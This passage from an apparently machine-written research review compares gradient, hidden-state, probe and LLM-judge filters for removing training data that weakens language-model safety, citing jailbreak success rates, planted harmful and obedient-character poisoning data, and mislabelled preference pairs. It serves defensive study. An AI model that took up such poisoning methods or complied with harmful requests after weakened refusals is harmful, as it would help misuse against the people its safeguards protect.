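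These four results are not fully independent, because all four models trained on the same filtered dataset. For Olmo and the 8B model, SimpleLoRIF's lead over the next-best filter was less than two standard errors. But SimpleLoRIF led on all four models, which is unlikely to be luck, and it also came first on a second safety test.

That second test, ActorBreaker, spreads a harmful request over a conversation. It starts with innocent questions about people or objects connected with the topic and gradually steers the model towards the harmful answer. An attack counts as successful if any reply along any of its paths is unsafe. The differences between filters were smaller here:

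| Model | No filter | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43.0 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

SimpleLoRIF's average lead over the judge was 3.4 points, compared with 6.4 on GCG. Nearly two fifths of the attacks still succeeded after filtering.

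The filtered models were safer without becoming much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, SafeTulu changed the refusal rate by less than 4 points in either direction. Results on maths, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% without filtering to 46.1% with SafeTulu, but SafeTulu's choice of what to remove probably explains little of that gain. Random removal gave 45.2%, and the unfiltered runs varied so much that one of them had probably gone wrong.

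Reddy and colleagues don't report the models' ASR before fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell how much safety loss the filter prevented, or whether models with little earlier safety training had much safety to lose.

### The judge ran out of scores

SimpleLoRIF's large lead over the judge suggests that reading the text isn't enough to find the examples that damage safety, but the judge's coarse scoring may explain part of that lead. The judge gave each of nearly a million examples a whole number from 0 to 5, so very large numbers of them would have tied, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random.

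Reddy and colleagues' breakdown of the removed data suggests that the judge filter chose many examples at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven parts of Tulu 3, including maths, code, tables and science, while SimpleLoRIF's removal rates for three maths subsets ranged from 7.9% to 19.4%. Reddy and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that gradients detect something beyond surface content. A simpler explanation for the judge filter's similar rates is that the judge gave almost all of these examples the same low score, and the filter then picked about 15.5% of them at random to reach its 20% quota.

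If so, it is possible to estimate how much the judge really chose. Let $f$ be the share of Tulu 3 that scored above the tie. The filter removed all of those examples and about 15.5% of the rest:

$$f+0.155\,(1-f)=0.20,\qquad f\approx0.053.$$

The judge would then have picked out only about 5% of the dataset, and nearly three quarters of the examples its filter removed would have been chosen at random.

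Reddy and colleagues also varied the amount they removed, using Llama 3.2 1B and the GCG test, and the results fit this explanation:

| Share removed | LLM judge, ASR % | SimpleLoRIF, ASR % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 (1.5) | 38.0 (1.5) |
| 5% | 36.3 (1.9) | 35.0 (1.5) |
| 10% | 35.0 (1.5) | 33.7 (1.2) |
| 20% | 39.0 (1.6) | 30.3 (0.3) |
| 40% | 43.0 (2.5) | 39.0 (0.6) |

SimpleLoRIF led by only 1.3 points at both 5% and 10%, which is well within the noise. At 5%, the judge would have chosen almost all of the same examples for removal. The lead grew to 8.7 points at 20%, and it is 4.7 points when each filter uses its own best setting.

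Reddy and colleagues conclude that beyond about 10%, the judge can no longer find data that truly damages safety, but it may only have been unable to rank that data. A classifier that outputs a probability, or a reward model with a continuous score, could rank examples that this judge scored equally. SimpleLoRIF's ranking was still useful between 10% and 20%, which is evidence in its favour, but a fair comparison needs another filter that can also rank those examples.

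Removing 40% of the data by gradient score raised the attack success rate (ASR) to about the level seen after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data. Without randomly removing the same amount for comparison, it's hard to tell whether the filter had started to delete protective examples or the dataset had become too small.

### What SimpleLoRIF removed

SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the two subsets with safety training data. The judge removed similar shares (32.8% of WildJailbreak and 44.3% of WildGuardMix), so the problem isn't limited to gradients. Both filters probably flag examples about harmful topics even when the answer is a refusal.

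SimpleLoRIF might have lowered the ASR further if it had not filtered out the refusals. The older score subtracts similarity to safe answers, which is the obvious way to keep refusals, but it still filtered poorly.

Some of these deletions may have been useful. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that only sound harmful, paired with helpful answers, and those could encourage compliance. The filter may also remove some kinds of refusal more often than others. In one pair of examples that Reddy and colleagues print, it removed a one-sentence refusal and kept a longer one that suggested a legal alternative. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the ones it kept. A simple experiment would be to exempt both subsets from filtering and retrain. Anyone with enough computing power could try this using the tool Reddy and colleagues released for filtering only selected parts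 of Tulu 3.

Elsewhere in the dataset, the filter removed some unexpected kinds of example disproportionately often. Among maths problems that the model solves by running Python, it removed those with a crashed program at 1.71 times the average rate for that subset. It removed requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the average rate for their subset, and English conversations at 1.46 times the average rate for WildChat, a collection of real chats. It also removed a conversation in which the user says "hi" and the model offers to help. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that they haven't tested whether any of these features causes safety loss.

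Answer length could account for part of the ranking. The removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the kept ones in six of the 11 largest subsets, about the same length in three or four, and longer in WildChat. A filter that deleted the shortest examples would therefore remove some, but not all, of the same data.

Reddy and colleagues didn't test a length filter, BM25, a text encoder or a hidden-state score. Research on data attribution gives little basis for guessing how these would have done, since *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. The missing hidden-state score is the most serious gap, because LARF and DataShield ranked Alpaca and Dolly much better than He and colleagues' gradient score did in the selection tests.

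### Hidden-state filters on Alpaca and Dolly

Zhang and colleagues compared gradient and hidden-state filters on smaller datasets. They drew 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, removed the 20% that each method ranked riskiest, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table shows ASR (%) on DirectHarm4. "Gradient matching" is He and colleagues' score, and asterisks mark results that are probably unreliable.

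| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | GradSafe | Gradient matching | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 74.3* | 78.5* | 66.8 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 47.0 |
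| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 43.8 | 34.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5* | 74.3* | 56.5 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

The asterisks mark repeated rows. GradSafe's results on Dolly are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on all three question sets. The results for gradient matching with Llama 3 on Dolly are also identical to those for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly. Two different models are very unlikely to match on three tests to two decimal places, so at least one row in each pair is probably a copying error. The table doesn't show which rows are right.

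In the four settings without repeated rows, gradient matching lowered the ASR by an average of 6.6 points compared with no filter. SEAL lowered it by 17.9 points, LARF by 22.1 and DataShield by 26.8. Even if the tables contain a few more errors, the hidden-state methods were clearly better filters than the older gradient score.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test random removal, so part of each reduction could come from training on 8,000 examples instead of 10,000. That could matter for a drop of 6.6 points, though it matters little for a drop of 27. They also left out Llama Guard, which might have done as well as gradient matching, since the examples each method ranked riskiest did about equal damage in the selection tests.

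None of the filters made Dolly safe to fine-tune on. After DataShield removed the fifth of the data it ranked riskiest, Llama 3 fine-tuned on the rest still answered 60% of the harmful requests, up from about 13% before fine-tuning. In the selection test, training the same model on only the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked safest gave an ASR of 2%. The ranking was therefore informative, but removing a fifth of the data was far too little.

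The older gradient score also took far longer than LARF and DataShield to rank the data, and needed about twice as much GPU memory (31 GB). GradSafe took 6.5 hours and 47.5 GB for 10,000 examples, and SEAL was the slowest, taking 40 hours on two GPUs.

SimpleLoRIF has largely removed this disadvantage, and gradient filters are no longer too slow for large datasets. It scored about 115,000 examples per GPU-hour, compared with about 60,000 for LARF and 2,900 for the older gradient score. The comparison favors SimpleLoRIF because Reddy and colleagues used faster GPUs and a model with less than a tenth of the parameters. A hidden-state score would also be faster with such a small model.

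### Finding planted examples

Harmful examples are easier to filter out when they have been added to an otherwise harmless dataset and clearly differ from the rest of it. Hu and colleagues tested GradShield in this setting by mixing 1,000 ordinary examples, mainly chat summaries, with 100 harmful ones. They filtered the mixture and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on what remained, then asked the model 100 AdvBench questions and scored its replies with a keyword judge.

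They used three kinds of harmful data. LATharm pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. RTA comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke toxic replies. The identity-shift examples contain nothing openly harmful but train the model to play an obedient character. The table gives the ASR (%) for each kind, averaged over five seeds for identity shift.

| Defence | How it works | LATharm | RTA | Identity shift |
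|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation | Filters flagged examples | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard | Filters flagged examples | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| SEAL | Favours data that a trained ranker rates as safe | 98 | 15 | – |
| SafeInstr | Adds 100 safety examples | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| BackdoorAlign | Adds 11 safety examples with a secret prefix | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| SafeLoRA | Adjusts the weights after training | 99 | 18 | 62 |
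| GradShield | Filters by gradient score | 1 | 6 | 1 |

GradShield worked well on all three datasets. Its lead over Llama Guard was small on LATharm, where the harm is obvious, and very large on identity shift, where a classifier has little to detect. On RTA, two defences that add safety examples did better than GradShield, although the data did little damage even without a defence. When Hu and colleagues mixed LATharm with news classification, maths or science questions, GradShield kept the ASR at 5% or below. It also kept the ASR at 1% or below on three other models.

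These results are weak evidence about benign fine-tuning. In a separate check, Hu and colleagues trained a model only on benign data, and its average harmfulness stayed near 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is a clear refusal. The benign data therefore caused almost no safety loss for a filter to prevent. The baselines were also limited. Both classifiers removed only the examples they flagged, and Hu and colleagues didn't compare GradShield with random removal, hidden states or He and colleagues' score. Identity-shift answers typically include a statement that the model is obedient, so a search for such statements might have found them too.

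A second experiment with planted data had a very different result. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, meaning the model gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to finance. Rosser and Lee used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, retrained the model after each removal and counted the misaligned replies.

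| Filter | Risky examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned replies, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 4,249 | 12.2 |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7 |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0 |

EK-FAC is a gradient method that also corrects for the curvature of the loss. The activation method finds examples that shift the model's hidden states in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour. The probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The judge is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which reads each example.

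The judge did much better than the other filters, probably because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC beat random removal by less than 2 points. It found more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but the model trained on the remaining data gave twice as many misaligned replies as the one trained after activation filtering. EK-FAC may have missed the most damaging examples, or the difference may partly be noise, since Rosser and Lee don't report how much results varied between training runs.

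### Behaviours that filtering doesn't change

The planted-data experiment was only a check that the methods worked. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee tried to filter out behaviours that a model picks up from a normal training dataset. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its chat training, using LoRA and about 25,000 examples from the model's own training data. They looked at seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked as most responsible, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal.

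For most behaviours, no method did clearly better than random removal. Less than 0.2% of the training documents contained the word "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but removing the top 10% of documents didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, most of the behaviours appeared anyway. They suspect the model had already learned them as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any chat training brings out that character.

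Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest made the model refuse less. Training on code alone didn't teach it to refuse, but refusals came back when Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of those examples to the coding data. Probes and judges were the most effective methods here, ahead of gradients, and the probe took much less computation than the judge.

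This experiment started with a model that had no chat training, and the filter removed the examples that teach refusal. It therefore can't show which benign examples would weaken refusals in a model that already refuses. But it suggests that deleting refusals from a training set can make a model noticeably less safe, so in SafeTulu, SimpleLoRIF's deletions from the two safety subsets may have cancelled out some of its benefit.

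### Mislabelled preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. After chat training, OLMo 2 7B goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Before DPO, the model almost always refuses harmful requests, but afterwards it complies with some if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It replied 100 times to each of 120 such requests from real users, and 7.6% of the replies were harmful.

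Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each prompt, they subtracted the average hidden state of the earlier model's refusal from that of the later model's harmful answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour, then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its preferred and rejected answers aligned with that direction. They compared this with LESS, the gradient method that He and colleagues had simplified, and with an LLM judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. After removing the highest-scoring pairs, they repeated the whole DPO stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

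| Filter | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| LESS (gradients) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Probe | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| LLM judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The main claim, that the probe achieves a 63% reduction and beats both alternatives, is based on removing 30,000 pairs, where the probe does best and LESS, the gradient method, does worst. LESS did best when it removed only 12,000 pairs, achieving a 59% reduction, slightly less than the probe's best. With 3,000 pairs removed, both LESS and the judge beat the probe.

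Many of these differences could be noise. The three random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, a spread of 1.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. At 30,000 pairs, the probe's lead over LESS (2.9 points) is larger than that spread, but its lead over the judge (0.8 points) is not. Xiao and Aranguri's confidence intervals don't include this variation, because they cover only the choice of test prompts.

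LESS got worse when it removed more data, whereas SimpleLoRIF kept improving with removals of up to 20% of Tulu 3. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients capture local effects on the loss, which become noisy for training examples unlike the target behaviour, while hidden states capture similarity of meaning. They didn't test this explanation.

Ranking the data with the probe took 12 GPU-hours, or about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version published by Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, puts the cost at a tenth of the alternatives "once the probe is trained". To find the 150 prompts, the researchers had generated about 3.2 million replies and rated them with another model. LESS used the same prompts, so it would also have needed this step, but the judge did not need it.

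The highest-ranked pairs were mostly labelling mistakes, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri also swapped the labels instead of deleting the pairs. Swapping 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe lowered the harmful rate to 1.7%, a 78% reduction. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so the ranking doesn't explain the whole effect.

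An even simpler filter did as well as the complicated ones. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. For each ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four models that contributed most to the top-ranked pairs, which reduced the harmful rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%. Goodfire reports that the set of four was different for each method, which suggests that removing other sets might also help. A comparison with four randomly chosen models would have tested this.

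The problem may extend beyond OLMo 2. According to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, DPO on the preference data for Tulu 3 and for newer OLMo models also makes models less robust to some harmful requests.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some harmful examples are easier to recognise by reading them. An LLM judge found almost all of the reckless financial advice and did well on the mislabelled pairs, because the problem was visible in the text. It did poorly on Tulu 3, which contains little openly harmful content, although ties in its scores made it look worse than it was. Llama Guard was good at catching harmful answers but poor at catching identity-shift examples. Gradient scores could therefore help most on benign data, but researchers have compared them with the fewest alternatives there.

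How well filtering works also depends on whether a small part of the data is responsible for the harm. The mislabelled pairs were a small minority, so deleting 3% of the dataset was enough to more than halve the harmful rate. If nearly every example pushes the model slightly in the same direction, no ranking can help much. In a related explanation for filters on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two unwanted behaviours largely to the model that wrote the training answers. A student model could pick up such traits from answers that don't show them, and deleting only the answers that do would then leave most of the cause in place. Safety loss from benign data seems to fall between these two cases, since removing a fifth of Dolly helped but left the models much less safe than before fine-tuning.

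The filters also used different information. After the model had learned the behaviour they wanted to remove, Xiao and Aranguri built their probe and their gradient targets from replies that showed that exact behaviour. SimpleLoRIF and DataShield need only general examples of harmful answers, so they could work before training.

Gradient filters also vary widely in performance. On Tulu 3, SimpleLoRIF beat He and colleagues' score by 6 points on average. On Alpaca and Dolly, LARF and DataShield beat the same score by 15 to 20 points, but with different models, data and test questions. These margins therefore can't show whether SimpleLoRIF or a hidden-state method is the better filter, and none of these studies tested both on the same dataset.

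## Why do gradient scores work in some settings and fail in others?

A gradient score depends on which anchors are used, whether the gradients are rescaled, how much of each answer is included, and at which weights the gradients are computed. Experiments show that safe anchors and rescaling can determine whether a score works at all. There is less evidence on the other choices. Some training settings also damage safety with almost any data, which limits how much a ranking of the data can predict.

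### The choice of anchors

The clearest evidence comes from removing the safe anchors. He et al. ranked the examples in Alpaca and in Dolly with and without the anchors, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples at each end of each ranking. The table shows ASR (%), with standard deviations in brackets. Fine-tuning on random examples gave an ASR of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly.

| Anchors | Alpaca, top | Alpaca, bottom | Dolly, top | Dolly, bottom |
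|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6 (17.2) | 53.1 (10.5) | 4.9 (1.2) | 47.9 (16.1) |
| Harmful and safe | 66.5 (5.5) | 3.8 (1.3) | 53.3 (17.4) | 17.5 (12.0) |

In the one-sided ranking of Dolly, the bottom examples did nearly six times as much harm as random ones, so the score was related to risk, but in the wrong direction. On Alpaca, examples at both the top and bottom of the ranking were dangerous.

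He et al. suspect a confounding factor but don't identify it. One possibility is that the one-sided score misses examples that make refusals less probable by more than they do harmful answers. Suppose a training example has similarity −0.04 to the harmful anchors and −0.10 to the safe ones. Training on it makes harmful answers a little less probable and refusals much less probable, so the model may comply more often. The one-sided score of −0.04 would put this example near the bottom of the ranking, while the bidirectional score of −0.04 + 0.10 = 0.06 would put it near the top. Refusals in the training data are a less likely explanation, because the researchers had already removed examples with typical refusal phrases.

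The choice of harmful anchors also seems to matter, but the evidence is weaker. On Alpaca, ten anchors about illegal activities gave a top-set ASR of 66.5%, and ten about hate speech gave 40.2%. Variation between training seeds is too small to explain that difference. But each category had only one draw of ten anchors, and another draw from the same category might have changed the result as much. In a separate set of runs, cutting the anchors from ten to five lowered the top-set ASR by 38 points. The illegal-activity anchors may also have given a higher ASR because many test questions ask for help with crimes, such as identity theft.

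The bottom of the ranking was more stable. With hate-speech anchors, the bottom set gave between 6.7% and 11.1%, depending on the safe anchors. With five or ten illegal-activity anchors, it gave about 6%. For this model, a poor choice of harmful anchors hurt the score's ability to find dangerous examples much more than its ability to find safe ones. This may be partly because even random Alpaca examples did little harm to Llama 2.

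### Why does a one-sided score work on Tulu 3?

Reddy and colleagues found that SimpleLoRIF filtered Tulu 3 better than the bidirectional score did, even though SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchors. The lack of safe anchors should have hurt more on Tulu 3 than on Dolly, because Tulu 3 contains many refusals, which a one-sided score tends to delete.

The number of harmful examples might explain this. SimpleLoRIF uses 43,469 unsafe answers where the original score used ten, and an average over many answers should depend less on the topic or wording of any one of them. In an experiment that fits this idea, Wang and colleagues removed the safety direction from SQSD, leaving only a danger direction learned from 3,000 unsafe examples. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the top-bottom gap fell only from 68.7 points to 64.5, although the fourth subset became more dangerous than the third. With only the safety direction,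 the gap was 20.9 points. A one-sided score can therefore separate the ends of a ranking well if it represents harm well enough.

But more anchors can't be the whole explanation. Reddy and colleagues built the bidirectional score's anchors from the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and that score still barely helped. There are at least three other candidates:

- **Clusters.** SimpleLoRIF compares each training example with the nearest cluster of unsafe answers, while the bidirectional score averages over every kind of harm at once, which may make it noisier.
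- **The safe answers.** A safe answer in PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't have to be a refusal. If many of them are helpful replies that avoid the harmful part, subtracting them would isolate the difference between complying and refusing less cleanly.
- **The test.** The one-sided score failed on the 100 examples at each end of the ranking, less than 1% of Dolly. A filter that deletes a fifth of a dataset could still work if the extremes were wrong but the top fifth as a whole was riskier than average.

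All three are guesses. Adding safe anchors to SimpleLoRIF, or replacing its clusters with a single average, would test the first two directly.

### Answer length

Rescaling the gradients also has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues left this step out of SQSD for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the ASR gap between the top and bottom subsets fell from 68.7 points to 12.5. The five subsets, from top to bottom, had ASRs of 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%, so the most dangerous examples were in the middle of the ranking. Answers in the top subset averaged only 12 tokens.

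In a model with two weights, for example, the danger direction might be (1, 0). A film review with the one-word answer "Positive" might have the gradient (2.8, 9.6), and a long list of party ideas might have (0.96, 0.28).

| Training example | Gradient length | Raw score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word label | 10 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| Long list | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The raw score ranks the label above the list, although most of the label's gradient is unrelated to danger, and rescaling reverses this order. In a dataset with a thousand similar labels, the raw score would rank all of them above any list.

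Short answers aren't necessarily safe. The risky examples that Zhang and colleagues found in Dolly had longer answers, while those that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter in about half of Tulu 3's largest subsets. Both results describe only the examples a score selected, so they don't show what caused the harm.

The mix of tasks could explain some of the disagreement. DataShield's low-risk Dolly examples were mostly tasks that need only short answers, such as classification, so the difference in length might come from the tasks. The Tulu 3 comparison was within subsets, which removes some of this problem, and it found a weaker relationship, mostly in the opposite direction.

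Fine-tuning on answers sorted by length is a more direct test, but the experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether very short answers are harmful. Neither experiment varied answer length while keeping the instructions fixed, so the effect of length itself is still unknown.

Rescaling may not completely remove the preference for short answers, either. He and colleagues print five of the top Alpaca examples chosen with hate-speech anchors, and all five have very short answers, including "8." and the names of three planets. Those they print for illegal-activity anchors include several long lists. Ten examples are far too few to establish a pattern, but the anchors could bring back a length bias that rescaling was supposed to remove.

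### The first ten tokens or the whole answer

He et al. write that gradients from the first few tokens were more informative, but they only report a comparison between five tokens and ten. Going from five to ten raised the top set's ASR by 10 points and barely changed the bottom set's. Since using more tokens helped, this comparison can't show that ten tokens are better than a whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue instead that using only ten tokens misses signals later in the answer. They cite the better results of DataShield, which averages over all the answer's tokens. But DataShield also uses hidden states instead of gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tokens.

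There is good evidence that the opening of a reply matters for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on high-risk examples changed models' predictions on harmful requests most in the first few tokens. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made fine-tuned models begin their replies with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for one version of Llama 3.1, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for a version with more safety training.

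These experiments examine how the model replies to harmful requests, but they don't show which part of a training answer changes those replies. The opening tokens plausibly do, since an answer that starts "1." teaches the model to start that way, but this is a guess. The later tokens of a long answer could also teach a general habit of complying.

Existing results don't settle whether the number of tokens used affects how well a gradient score works. SimpleLoRIF and SQSD both work well with longer text, but they differ from the original score in many other ways. Reddy and colleagues tried using fewer tokens in a speed test on maths problems. It worked, but they rejected it because they doubted that it would carry over to longer documents. The missing experiment is to compute the same score with 10 tokens, 50 tokens and the whole answer, and run a selection test on each ranking.

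### Later training steps

The gradient score from He et al. estimates the effect of one training step from the starting weights. How much this limits the score depends on how quickly fine-tuning damages safety.

In some of the original experiments, it happened almost immediately. The table shows results from runs by He and colleagues that used 100 examples each. The batch size and the number of passes determine the number of steps.

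| Batch size | Passes | Steps | Top 100, ASR % | Bottom 100, ASR % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 48.8 | 7.3 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 55.8 | 23.5 | 32.3 |

Five steps of fine-tuning on the top examples produced an ASR of 48.8%, and 25 steps raised it only to 54.8%. A gradient computed at the starting weights is a reasonable guide to a change that happens in five steps.

He and colleagues also trained on the top 100 GSM8K problems and found that batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50. They suggest that small batches fit the score better because it is computed for one example at a time. The table gives little support to this explanation. Halving the batch size raised the ASR by 7 points for the top examples and by 16 for the bottom ones, so the ranking separated them less well. Smaller batches also mean more training steps for the same number of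 passes, which could do more damage with any data. The figures have no standard deviations, so the gap could have narrowed by chance.

During longer training, safety can decline at a different rate than it did at the start. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples with a low learning rate, tracking how far the weights moved along the danger direction and how safe a reward model rated the replies. At first, the weights moved quickly, from 0 to about 6, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the safety score dropped below 1. A gradient score computed at the start therefore describes the model while its safety is still fairly robust.

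Computing SQSD's gradients at weights where safety was less sensitive nearly halved the ASR gap between the top and bottom subsets for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the only setting where this was tested. The gap shrank mainly because the top subset's ASR fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. The ranking still worked fairly well, with ASRs of 38.4%, 28.0%, 10.0%, 10.9% and 1.1% from the top subset to the bottom, whereas leaving out the rescaling ruined SQSD.

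Results on Llama 3.1 count against the idea that gradient matching failed on newer models mainly because it uses the starting weights. If that were the main cause, gradient matching should do worst where safety falls late in training. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's safety collapsed late on Dolly and declined more steadily on Alpaca. But gradient matching had its best result in their tests on Llama 3.1 with Dolly, and a much smaller gap on Alpaca. The comparison is rough because they tracked safety at a lower learning rate than they used to test the rankings.

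He et al. suggest using gradients from several points in training, but they leave this to future work. Testing that change alone would show whether it improves the score.

### When almost any data does damage

Alternatively, much of the safety loss may have little to do with which examples a developer chooses. Guo and colleagues tested this with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the released chat model and two with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The larger dataset paired harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with refusals written by GPT-4o.

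Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate and batch size as the original experiments. The examples were either random or the lowest-ranked by one of two gradient scores. These scores were similarity to the gradient of openly harmful data and Self-Inf-N, the method of Guan and colleagues. GPT-4o mini judged the replies to HEx-PHI, and the results are averages over two seeds.

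| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before, ASR % | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest Self-Inf-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Fine-tuning on even the examples least similar to harmful data left the ASR above 52%. For the released model, random examples raised the ASR by 70.0 points and the least similar ones raised it by 46.5, so choosing by gradient avoided about a third of the increase. It avoided 35% for the second version and only 14% for the third. Self-Inf-N did worse, and for the third version its lowest-ranked examples were more harmful than random ones.

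Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict, meaning updates that push against safety, affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. They also write that the highest-ranked examples did about as much harm as the others, but their table omits them. Random data already reached 83%, so the highest-ranked examples could add at most 17 points. A score can look useless at the top of its ranking because there is little room for more harm. Random Alpaca examples reached only 13.0% in the original Llama 2 experiments, which left far more room for an increase.

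The experiment is weaker evidence about what a good gradient score could achieve. As described, the first score uses no safe anchors, which He and colleagues found their ranking needed. Self-Inf-N measures the size of a gradient, not whether it conflicts with safety. A better ranking might have found 100 examples that did much less harm, so 52.7% is an upper limit on the ASR that the released model would have after fine-tuning on the 100 least harmful examples.

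### How much depends on the training method?

In the same study, this general damage depended heavily on how the model was trained. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca with LoRA. The table gives the ASR (%) on HEx-PHI after training on 100 or 5,000 examples.

| Model | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, released | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
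| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, released | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, about 10,000 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

With LoRA, 100 examples caused no safety loss in either released model. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the difference may not come from LoRA alone.

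Full fine-tuning also damaged Llama 3.1's general knowledge. The released model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A lower learning rate might have avoided much of this damage. When Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B at a tenth of that rate, even their riskiest 1,000 examples gave an ASR of only 10.7%. But general damage can't explain all of the safety loss, because the released Qwen2.5 lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

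If a training run would do most of its damage to safety regardless of the data, no ranking of examples can predict most of that damage. This seems nearly true of full fine-tuning in the study by Guo and colleagues, but it isn't true of benign fine-tuning in general. In LoRA experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that DataShield ranked safest and got an ASR of 0.75% on DirectHarm4, compared with 11.0% before training. Training the same model on SQSD's safest Alpaca subset gave an ASR of 0.4% on a different test.

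General damage can't explain why gradient matching did badly in those LoRA experiments, because other scores picked out very safe and very dangerous examples in the same datasets. Gradient matching missed many of these large differences. Its anchors and the way each group implemented it are more likely causes.

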